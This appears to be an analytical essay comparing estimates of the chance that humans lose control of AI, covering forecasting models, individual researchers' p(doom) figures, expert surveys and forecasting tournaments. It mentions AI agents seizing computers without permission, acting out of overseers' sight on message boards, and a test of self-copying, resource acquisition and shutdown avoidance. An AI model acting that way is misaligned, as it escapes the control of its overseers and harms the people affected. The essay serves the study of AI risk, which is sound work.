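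Bates's model assumes only one relevant AGI, but an intelligence explosion would produce many. He acknowledges that the model would be badly wrong if containing one AGI did not ensure that people could contain the next.

### A model that starts from catastrophes of all kinds

An entry to a 2023 contest run by Open Philanthropy approached the problem from the other end. It began with the chance of any AI-related catastrophe and then estimated what share of such catastrophes would come from a loss of control. The starting figures came from Metaculus, a forecasting website:

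1. Forecasters gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100.
2. They gave a 46% chance that a global catastrophe, if one happened, would be due to AI. Multiplying the two gives about 17%.
3. The entrants took the chance of AGI by 2070 to be about 65%. Dividing 17% by 65% gives about 26%, their estimate of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070.

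They then divided catastrophes into 16 scenarios, according to whether competition was intense, whether AI progress was fast, whether one AI system or several dominated, and whether the AI was misaligned. For each scenario, they judged how likely the catastrophe was to involve a loss of control and whether humanity could recover. The results, all conditional on AGI by 2070, were as follows:

| | Loss of control | Other causes | Total |
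|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity cannot recover | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Humanity can recover | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Any AI-related catastrophe | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

(The rows and columns do not all add up exactly because of rounding.)

The "other causes" include nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely while people remain in control of it. The other causes account for about half of the 12% risk of permanent catastrophe. If the model is right, even perfect control of AI would leave a risk of about 6%.

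Starting with the probability of any AI-related catastrophe ensures that the probabilities of the different kinds add up to that total. Estimating each danger separately could easily produce a total above 100%. But every figure in the table depends on the initial 26%. If the Metaculus forecasters overestimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by a factor of two, each figure should be half as large. The entrants admit that they do not know how the forecasters arrived at their answers.

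The 26% also covers only catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of the population, so the 6% leaves out any AI takeover that kills fewer people.

The model includes the speed of AI progress, but it doesn't help much with an intelligence explosion either. The entrants' figures imply that the AI is misaligned in about 72% of catastrophes when progress is fast, compared with 58% when it is slow. These percentages cover only cases where a catastrophe happens, so they cannot show whether an explosion would make one more likely.

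### Whether long chains give answers that are too low

Yudkowsky thinks nobody should estimate a probability by multiplying the probabilities of a long series of steps, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. The article *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who argued in August 2015 that Donald Trump had to get through six stages to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage and therefore about a 2% chance overall.

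By late March, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied that he had at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him about 75%. The low initial estimate may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. The clearer mistake was to assume that a candidate who had passed four difficult stages would still have only an even chance at each of the others.

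The same mistake is easy to make about control. Suppose controlling a superintelligence is equally likely to turn out easy or hard. There are three ways in which developers must fail before they lose control, and each has a 10% chance if control is easy and a 90% chance if it is hard. Considered alone, each failure has a 50% chance. Multiplying 50% three times gives 12.5%. But the correct answer is

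½ × 0.1³ + ½ × 0.9³ = 36.5%

The chain gives the same answer if we use the right conditional probabilities. The first failure has a 50% chance. If it happens, control is probably hard, so the second has an 82% chance. After two failures, the third has an 89% chance. Any lower number for the third would be wrong, though a cautious person might hesitate to give 89% for something so uncertain.

Part of Yudkowsky's objection is that people tend to avoid probabilities close to 100%, so an analyst can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. If ten steps each have a probability of 99%, the probability of all ten is about 90%. If people give each step only 90% because 99% sounds arrogant, the result falls to about 35%.

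Carlsmith anticipated both problems, so he reworked his argument with only three premises, giving 65% for timelines, 35% for alignment difficulty and 20% for a catastrophic loss of power. This also comes to about 5%. The agreement is only weak evidence that his longer chain was sound, because he had the original six numbers in mind and was trying to be consistent. He adds that shorter arguments can create the opposite error by hiding how many things have to happen. For example, someone asked only whether AI will take over may not think about how people would fight back.

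#### Many routes to failure

Another objection is that some of the steps may not be necessary. Carlsmith grants that AI systems could cause a catastrophe without satisfying every premise, for example if someone with no strong incentive built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. He regards his figure as a lower bound, though he added only a percentage point or two for other routes, which suggests he did not think they increased the risk much.

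In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares argues that most possible futures end in ruin and that humanity has to follow a narrow path to avoid them. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. On this view, survival rather than catastrophe requires a long chain of successes. Eli Lifland made a related criticism in his review of Carlsmith's report, which asks how humanity might suffer a catastrophe. He argued that Carlsmith could instead have asked how humanity would reach a state in which catastrophe was extremely unlikely.

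If people are reluctant to give extreme probabilities, a long chain lowers the estimate of whichever outcome the analyst puts at the end of it. Suppose survival requires six successes, and someone gives each an 80% chance. The chance of survival is then 26%, and the chance of ruin is 74%. If the same person were instead asked about six steps required for ruin and gave each of those 80%, the chance of ruin would be 26%.

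Soares therefore has to show that the successes he lists are all necessary, just as Carlsmith has to show that his steps to catastrophe are. Some of Soares's successes may be substitutes for one another. If developers fail to align an AI system, they might still contain it, and if they fail to contain it, governments might still shut it down. But one company's success may not be enough if a less careful company fails.

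#### How large the bias is

People remember Silver's failed prediction because Trump won, so it can't show how often chains give answers that are too low. A better test is to compare the product of people's answers with the figure they give when asked directly. In Bates's survey, the direct estimate was 23.2% and the product was 18.7%. Among the self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worried about the multiple-stage fallacy in his review of Carlsmith's report, gave 65% overall, while his answers to the six premises multiply to about 44%.

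In each case, the direct estimate was 1.2 to 1.5 times the calculated one. For the superforecasters it was about five times as high, but multiplying medians may explain some of that gap. The direct estimates are not necessarily more accurate, since people may pay too little attention to ways a catastrophe could be averted. Still, the differences suggest that the choice of method can change an answer by a moderate amount.

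The disagreements among Carlsmith's reviewers are much larger. Ben Garfinkel's figures for the three control steps multiply to about 2%, and raising that by half to correct for the length of the chain would bring it to only about 3%. Soares's last two figures multiply to 90%, although they also cover whether the outcome would be a catastrophe. Garfinkel thinks developers will probably find it easy to select AI systems that do not seek power, while Soares thinks developers will almost certainly fail.

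## Estimates by individual researchers

Carlsmith's reviewers all answered the same questions. Most other people who have published estimates chose their own questions, so their answers are harder to compare. People in the field call such an estimate a p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Long lists of these estimates circulate online, often with little information about what would count as doom, by when it would happen, or how hard each person assumed others would try to prevent it.

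In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (September 2026), Paul Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. In the November lectures he published with Wiblin, he said that an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

When asked for his p(doom) in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave a 35% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI. The episode was recorded about five months before its release. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gave two figures that depend on how hard companies try to make AI safe.

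In September, CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quoted Max Tegmark on the risk of losing control and Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, on the risk of extinction. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade a not unreasonable estimate, though the estimate was not his own.

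| Person | Date | Event | Time limit | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | None | 4%; 15% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | None | People build AI as fast and easily as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Greenblatt | Undated | Takeover by misaligned AI | None | None | 35% |
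| Alexander | June 2026 | The first AI systems past the point of no return want to eliminate humanity | None | Companies do only the safety work that ordinary incentives encourage | 50% |
| Alexander | June 2026 | Same | None | Companies make their current effort | 20% |
| Tegmark | September 2026 | Loss of control | Next few decades | An unfettered race to build billions of superintelligent robots | "Way above 50%" |
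| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None | More than 10% |
| Hinton | 2026 | Human extinction through AI | Ten years | None | Finds 10% not unreasonable |
| Soares | 2022 | Ruin | Our lifetimes | None | Above 90% |

None of these estimates is exactly the probability of losing control given an intelligence explosion. Christiano's September figures allow for the chance that no explosion happens. Tegmark assumed that superintelligence would be built, but he did not say how likely an unfettered race is. Hubinger's estimate excludes takeovers that people survive. If half of all takeovers would kill everyone, his answer would imply a more than 20% chance of a takeover within the decade.

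### Christiano's coin flip

Christiano means a complete takeover, in which anyone who wanted to stop the AI systems, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. His September figures concern much the same event. The highest of his three numbers is still more than twelve times the lowest, mainly because the time limits and conditions differ.

Someone could consistently put the risk at 4% for the next year and nearly 50% in the long run. A risk of 4% in the first year and 15% over three years implies about 6% a year in the second and third years. If the risk then stayed at 6% a year, the total would reach about 45% after a decade. Christiano has not made this projection, and the yearly risk could fall sharply if people got through the arrival of superintelligence safely.

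The coin-flip estimate also applies only if developers take the fastest and easiest route. Christiano doesn't expect them to, so he hopes the real probability is much lower, but he still calls the risk "exceptionally high" with realistic policy responses. Wiblin's introduction to the lectures puts the risk at perhaps 50% without significant additional precautions. This condition is looser, because a company that kept only its current precautions would meet it but might still be much more careful than one taking the fastest and easiest route.

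Constantin's headline figure of about 10% for the next year is also less definite than it looks. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as saying that the risk looks more like 10% than 1%. Since 4% is also proportionally closer to 10% than to 1%, the remark doesn't show that Christiano's estimate had risen since September. He added that the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that slowed them much.

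His estimate of the chance of losing control in an explosion depends on how likely he thinks an explosion is. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said in November that two months earlier he had given a sustained acceleration of AI progress a 50% chance. If all of his 15% came from futures with such an acceleration, his estimates imply about a 30% chance that people would lose control in those futures. The true figure would be higher if the acceleration might begin only after the three years, and lower if people could also lose control without it.

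That 30% accounts for any slowdown he expects. He is much more pessimistic about what happens if alignment methods don't improve. In the September statement, he wrote that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment.

### Why Christiano became more worried

In 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at about 20%. He also gave about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, through a takeover or otherwise. Stiripesurse's *Viitorul nu sună prea bine* reports that Christiano told the podcast Bankless there was perhaps a 10–20% chance of a takeover with many or most people dead.

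His 50% estimate from 2023 covered many kinds of disaster, whereas his current 50% covers only a takeover on a reckless path, so the two can't be compared directly. His overall estimates for a takeover are more comparable. In September he gave a 15% chance of one in the next three years alone, nearly as high as his earlier 20%, which covered the whole development of powerful AI and had no fixed date.

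The main reason is the speed of AI progress. Christiano told Patel that underestimating it was the most obvious mistake in his past predictions. In his second lecture, he cited a test of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. A year earlier, AI systems had done less than 2% of them acceptably, and by November they could do around 40%.

He was also alarmed by mathematics, where he thinks AI brought more progress in October than there had been in the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he connects this to an intelligence explosion because machine learning resembles mathematics and might see a similar surge. In his account, machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but AI companies are putting more money and attention into automating it.

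Some of his evidence is hard for others to check. He takes data from Anthropic as a sign that the pace of AI progress has roughly doubled over the last 6–12 months. Three METR researchers spent weeks examining the company's private data and reached a similar conclusion, but Infobae reports that they could not publish the results.

By November, Christiano had raised his probability of a sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds, though he said the data deserved little confidence. If he still put the chance of losing control in that case at 30%, his three-year estimate for loss of control would rise from 15% to about 20%. The autumn's news therefore justifies only a moderate increase. It concerns whether an explosion will happen, and it affects the chance of controlling one mainly because people would probably have less time to prepare.

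He has different reasons for doubting that people could control an intelligence explosion, which concern what agents learn from training that rewards high scores. In September he wrote that the year's incidents had shown that the danger was more than theoretical.

Christiano does not claim to have calculated any of his numbers. He said in the first lecture that there was no quantitative model and no reference class, meaning a set of similar past events whose frequency one could count. Any estimate, whether 10%, 50% or 90%, would express a subjective opinion. Readers can still learn from his numbers roughly how large he thinks the danger is, and whether new evidence has changed his mind. But they can check the numbers only by checking his reasons, and the difference between 15% and 20% means little.

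People have also questioned the motives behind such numbers. Infobae cites Gizmodo's point that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from a sense of urgency, although Gizmodo thought it would be cynical to consider only that. Several commenters on Christiano's September statement suspected the opposite bias, that joining OpenAI's board had made him soften his tone.

### How much depends on effort

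Greenblatt's 35% has no condition attached, so it averages over everything that governments and companies might do. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, breaks the possibilities down by how much political will there is to deal with misalignment:

- Under Plan A, countries cooperate closely and spend about ten years on safety while AI advances slowly.
- Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years for safety work.
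- Under Plan C, the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment, then hands the work over to AI systems quickly and perhaps clumsily.
- Under Plan D, the company's leaders show little interest, and a small team does what it can with limited computing power.
- Under Plan E, almost nobody makes an effort, and the most useful thing to do is to build political will.

He estimates that the risk of a takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. These estimates differ by a factor of more than ten, even though his beliefs about the technology are the same for each plan.

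An overall estimate should equal the average of the risks under the five plans, weighted by how likely each plan is. If only Plans A and E were possible, an average of 35% would require a 59% chance of Plan A and a 41% chance of Plan E. Greenblatt gives the middle plans a large role, since he concludes that people should mostly work on making Plans C and D go better. But politics could still matter a lot, because shifting ten percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A would reduce the overall risk by almost seven points, even if alignment were just as hard.

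Plan A would also largely prevent an intelligence explosion by spreading the advances over a decade, so its 7% is a poor guide to whether people could control one. Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of losing control of an actual explosion is probably above 35%, for two reasons. Excluding Plan A, the safest plan, raises the average. He also does not count takeovers after which the AI turns out to behave reasonably, even though people would have lost control in those cases too.

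He puts the chance of any catastrophic outcome at 50%, which includes the 35%. The other 15 percentage points cover dangers such as an authoritarian seizure of power.

Alexander's estimate is 50% under ordinary corporate incentives and 20% with the effort companies are making now. He thinks having a really good alignment team with plenty of time, rather than a rushed, mediocre one, makes a difference of 20 percentage points.

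The event he describes is unusual because it concerns what AI systems want, but nobody could plausibly stop them past the point of no return, so they would probably get what they want. The 20% doesn't cover every way of losing control, however. If humanity avoids elimination, he gives a 30% chance that its potential is permanently curtailed in some other way, for example by partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values or an engineered pandemic. Thirty percent of the remaining 80% is 24%, which brings his total for both outcomes to 44%. Only some of that 24% involves losing control to AI systems, so his probability of losing control to them is between 20% and 44%.

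Alexander puts the risk at 20%, an estimate he settled on before he thought a pause was realistic. He now gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return. He does not lower his estimate in proportion, to 12%, for two reasons. Pauses are more likely in worlds where alignment would have gone fairly well anyway, and a pause would mostly postpone the danger, perhaps for a long time, rather than remove it. He also admits that he rounds his numbers and may be attached to 20% because it sounds neither too high nor too low.

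### What the low estimates are about

Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, said in 2024 that AI was less likely than an asteroid to wipe people out. Lists of p(doom) figures usually record this as a probability below 0.01%. The AI researcher Gary Marcus expects AI to worsen serious risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but Antena 3 reports that he sees no credible scenario for human extinction in the near term.

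Marcus's view is about extinction and the near future, so it implies little about who would be in control after an intelligence explosion. The same is true of doubts about the pace of AI. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, for example, told CBS News that today's AI systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. If an explosion began next year, she would have been wrong about the pace of AI, but that wouldn't determine what she should think about control.

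The title of an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Alignment with Awakening* (July 2026), gives David Dalrymple's p(doom) as "Down to 5%". Dalrymple used to work on using mathematical proofs to make AI safe. He now thinks global coordination on the safe use of AI is no longer plausible, and that the crucial question is whether aligned AI systems can recognise shared notions of good and form coalitions to defend them.

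This combination makes the 5% hard to compare with Christiano's numbers. A coalition of benevolent AI systems might protect humanity without taking orders from it. It is unclear whether Dalrymple would count that as doom, but under a strict definition, humans could be said to have lost control if the systems overrode their wishes.

Some people give low estimates for loss of control itself. Ben Garfinkel's probabilities for Carlsmith's three control steps multiply to about 2%, and David Thorstad's multiply to far less. These probabilities are conditional on powerful, planning AI systems being possible and on people having strong reasons to build them, so faster AI progress alone would not refute them.

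Daniel Kokotajlo expects the default path to lead to an AI takeover, according to a summary of his interview with Luisa Rodriguez. The summary gives no probability, but when he reviewed Carlsmith's report he put the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 at 65%. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of disaster if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods.

### The disagreement that remains

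Christiano's 4% and Greenblatt's 35% differ by a factor of almost nine, but much of that gap disappears when both are converted to estimates of the same event. Christiano's September figures suggest a roughly 30% chance that people lose control once AI progress takes off, given the effort he expects, and Greenblatt's suggest a chance above 35%, given the effort he expects. Alexander's range of 20% to 44% overlaps with both, although he was considering the first AI systems past the point of no return, however quickly they arrive. These conversions are rough, but the three seem to disagree much less about control than their headline numbers suggest.

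Soares and Garfinkel still disagree with this group after the questions are matched. Moving from 35% to Soares's 90% means multiplying the odds by about 17. In the earlier example, incidents like those of 2026 were one and a half times as likely if control was going to fail as if it was not. Someone at 35% would need about seven independent pieces of evidence of that strength to reach 90%, and about eight pointing the other way to reach Garfinkel's 2%.

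Much of the disagreement is about how much we can infer from today's AI systems about much more capable ones. Alexander finds it encouraging that language models are surprisingly friendly and already understand human values. He also finds emergent misalignment hopeful, because it suggests that "good" and "evil" may be fairly coherent directions inside a model, so training the model towards some kinds of good behaviour might also produce others. Soares doesn't think friendly behaviour in today's models is much of a guide to what a system would do once nobody could stop it.

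The published estimates may understate how much people disagree, because some people defer to others' views. In a 2024 discussion with METR, Hinton put the risk above 50% based on his own view of the arguments, but at 10–20% after taking other people's opinions into account. Alexander gives about equal weight to alignment specialists, who are mostly more pessimistic than he is, and to ordinary AI experts and the public, who are mostly less pessimistic. When people adjust their estimates towards each other's, several similar estimates can provide little more evidence than a single estimate.

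## Surveys and forecasting tournaments

Hinton and Alexander both adjusted their estimates after considering what other people thought. Surveys are a more systematic way to learn this, because all respondents answer the same question, including people who would never volunteer a p(doom). Since 2016, researchers have asked thousands of AI experts and forecasters with good track records about the dangers of AI. They have rarely asked about an intelligence explosion, so the answers are mostly indirect evidence about the chance of losing control of one.

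### What machine-learning researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the largest series of such surveys. It invites people who have recently published at leading machine-learning venues, and 2,778 of them took part in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives three versions of its question about extinction, of which each respondent saw one:

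- How likely are future AI advances to cause human extinction, or a disempowerment of humanity that is similarly permanent and severe?
- How likely is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" to cause the same outcome?
- How likely are future AI advances to cause it within the next 100 years?

The median answer was 10% for the version about control and 5% for the other two. AI Impacts' *FAQ* treats the similarity of these results as a sign that they are robust. But the version about control got the higher median, even though a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI cannot be more likely than one caused by AI advances, which includes it. No individual respondent was inconsistent, since nobody saw both versions. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

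The difference between medians of 5% and 10% is also smaller than it looks. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once that share passes one half. A change of wording that moved one respondent in eight could double the median.

The mean answer is higher than the median because a minority of researchers are very worried. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers to the general question in 2023 had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. Five answers of 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% would have the same median and mean, with the 65% answer contributing most of the mean. The median describes the typical researcher, while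 the mean is the probability you would get if you thought each respondent equally likely to be right.

AI Impacts carried out its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer to the general question had risen from 5% to 10%, but the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. With 51% at or above 10%, the median only just reached its new value, so researchers had probably become only a little more worried even though the median doubled.

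AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for that survey and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580. Because nine in ten invited researchers did not reply, we can infer little about the whole field unless those who replied resemble those who did not. If 60% of those who did not reply would have answered 1% or less, the median for everyone invited would be no higher than 1%. There is no particular reason to think they would have, but the survey cannot rule it out. Portfolio adds that the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. None of the respondents knew about the incidents of 2026 when they answered.

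### How much depends on who answers

Who is asked can matter more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of an audience at a Harvard event on AI risk to nearly the same question as in the 2023 survey. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The new question added the word "unimpeded", and AI had advanced for more than two years since the 2023 survey. But people who attend an event on existential risk are likely to be more worried than most to begin with.

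Self-selection also affects surveys of specialists. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers attending a summit on existential security gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They had probably thought about the question much more than the average machine-learning researcher, but many had chosen their careers because they believed the risk was high. The opposite bias may affect people who build AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

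Kauk also put the general question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human one. In 88% of the answers, the most likely cause was loss of control. These answers shouldn't be counted as 241 more opinions, because the models were trained on human writing that includes earlier surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk himself doubts that the answers are independent judgements.

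### A tournament designed to bring people together

Surveys record people's first answers, but in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether people would agree after hearing each other's arguments. Superforecasters and subject experts estimated the chance of various disasters, first alone and then in teams, and were rewarded for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

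The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The median estimates for disasters caused by AI by 2100 were as follows:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Months of discussion did little to close the gap between the superforecasters and the experts. That is surprising if they disagreed mainly because each group knew things the other did not. The experts could have explained the technical arguments to the superforecasters and learned from them how often dramatic predictions fail.

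Some participants may not have tried very hard. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been those most committed to the subject. The institute therefore brought together a smaller group for a more focused debate.

### What the two sides disagreed about

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a second study, with 22 participants chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group, all of them subject experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other, although each came to understand the other's arguments.

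Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work. If all the risk comes from futures with such AI, dividing each group's risk estimate by 90% gives the risk conditional on such AI, which is about 22% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. The two groups therefore disagree almost entirely about what happens after powerful AI arrives.

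The two groups were much closer about the very long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severely bad effects on humanity within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. This question was much broader, because it counted large falls in population and widespread misery as well as extinction. Even so, the answers suggest that many sceptics do not think AI is harmless. They expect the world to change slowly, with more chances to notice trouble and deal with it. An intelligence explosion would cast doubt on that expectation, so some sceptics might become much more worried if they were sure one was coming.

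The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between concerned participants and sceptics by only about one percentage point. Concerned participants might already expect such abilities and so not be much more alarmed by them, while sceptics could accept the finding and still expect people to cope.

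The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 came close to meeting part of this test. They gained control of computers without permission, but they did not prevent OpenAI from turning them off. Incidents like this are unlikely to end the disagreement if even a direct demonstration of all three abilities would barely narrow it.

### The expert panel of 2026

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's members as AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong records. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* introduces the ninth wave of the survey, in which members estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population.

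Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the medians. They concern almost the same event as the 2022 tournament's figures, so the two are worth setting side by side:

| Median estimate of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
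| Experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 had risen tenfold, even though 2030 was four years closer. Their estimate for the whole century had hardly changed. The experts were mostly different people from those in 2022, so their much lower estimates do not show that anyone had become less worried. The tournament's AI experts included many who worked on existential risk, whereas the panel includes economists and people from industry. The panel answered in late spring, before the public learned about the attack on Hugging Face.

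When the panel's members assumed "rapid" AI progress, both groups' estimates roughly doubled, which would mean about 10% for experts and 5% for superforecasters by 2100. The difference between rapid and slower progress is larger than a doubling, because the original estimates already include some chance of rapid progress. For example, an expert might give a risk of 5% overall and 10% if progress is rapid, and think rapid progress has a 25% chance. Rapid progress then contributes 2.5 percentage points of her total, so the other 2.5 must come from the remaining 75% of futures, where the risk is about 3.3%, a third of what it is under rapid progress.

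The 25% in that example is invented, because the panel never gave a plain probability for rapid progress. In an earlier wave, the institute asked members to predict what share of the panel would eventually say that a rapid scenario best matched the state of AI in 2030. The average expert predicted 23%. The institute first reported this as though it were the chance of rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP* records that it corrected the wording after a critic objected. The two differ because a member could be certain that progress would be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

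Estimates are much higher when less severe harm counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over several anonymous rounds. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. But either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses would count as a catastrophe, so a bad enough series of cyberattacks might qualify without any AI system escaping human control. This result is therefore consistent with that of the institute's panel, whose experts gave 0.3% for the same date.

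### Questions that nobody may be able to settle

Prediction platforms accept forecasts from anyone and need a rule for deciding what happened in order to score them. The Metaculus questions used in the 2023 contest entry depend on how many people die, so they would not cover a takeover that left everyone alive.

A forecasting question about control itself would need a judge to decide when humans could no longer correct or stop an AI system. Even people inside the company responsible might find that hard to tell. OpenAI took 12 days to notice what its agents were doing on their second message board, and agents trying to hide would have been harder to find.

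Scoring creates another problem. A common method charges each forecaster a penalty equal to the square of the error. If the true chance of a takeover is 20% and she forecasts q, her expected penalty is

0.8 × q² + 0.2 × (1 − q)²

A forecaster who believes the chance of an AI takeover is 20% minimizes her expected penalty by reporting 20%, provided that penalties are collected whether or not a takeover happens. But if nobody will collect them after a takeover, only the penalty for overestimating the risk remains, so she does best by reporting zero, whatever she believes. A prediction market has the same defect, since a bet on disaster is worthless if the winner cannot spend the money.

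The 2022 tournament rewarded participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say, which partly avoided the need to wait until 2100 to score their answers. But a participant who knew something the others had missed gained nothing by reporting it.

### What the answers imply about an explosion

None of these studies included a question about how likely people are to lose control if an intelligence explosion happens. The institute's question about rapid progress is fairly close, and so is the question about an existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070, to which the superforecasters' answer was 6%. But AI could progress rapidly for years without AI systems taking over the research, and AGI could arrive without an explosion.

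*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first AI Impacts survey, in which researchers answered separate questions about an intelligence explosion and about the outcome of advanced AI. The median researcher put a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome from machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. 12% of respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was quite likely (more than 80%) to be broadly correct, and 26% thought this was quite unlikely (at most 20%).

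Two such answers from the same person set a limit on the conditional probability:

P(loss given explosion) ≤ P(loss) / P(explosion)

A researcher who assigns a 5% chance to people losing control and a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion could consistently put the chance of losing control in an explosion anywhere from 0% to 25%. If she assigns the explosion an 80% chance, the maximum is 6.25%. The published totals do not show whether the researchers who expected an explosion also expected disaster.

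In an October 2026 poll, Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether an AI system capable of improving itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% found this very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible and 8% not plausible at all. These shares cannot be turned into a probability, because someone who thinks a danger has a 5% chance of happening might well call it very plausible. The question also did not separate loss of control from people misusing the system.

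Interviews can show what people worry about, even if they don't show how likely people think it is. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers' most common concerns were the concentration of power and AI progress accelerating in secret. Both differ from AI systems escaping control, though secrecy would make an escape harder for outsiders to notice.

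The outcomes in the larger studies do not match loss of control either. The institute's panel estimated deaths, which leaves out a takeover that kills few people and includes disasters that people cause with AI. One of the more optimistic members thought so many deaths would most plausibly result from human decisions, with AI in a supporting role. The panel's estimate of 5–10% under rapid progress could therefore be higher or lower than the chance of losing control. AI Impacts' second version comes closest because it mentions the inability to control AI and counts permanent disempowerment. But its 10% estimate is unconditional and may partly reflect the question's wording.

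### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on probabilities like these. In their view, a probability can be justified in three ways, and none of them works here.

One way to estimate the probability of losing control of an intelligence explosion is to count how often something similar has happened. An insurer can do this for house fires, but no species has ever built a superintelligence, so a forecaster has to choose what to compare it with. No earlier technology wiped out its inventors, but the arrival of a more intelligent species often went badly for the others. The estimate depends on which comparison the forecaster uses, and the data don't determine which is right.

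The second way is to derive the probability from a theory, as astronomers can do for asteroid collisions because they know how asteroids move. Nobody has a comparable theory of what goals AI systems will have or how well people will supervise them, and the mathematical models of oversight depend on quantities that nobody has measured.

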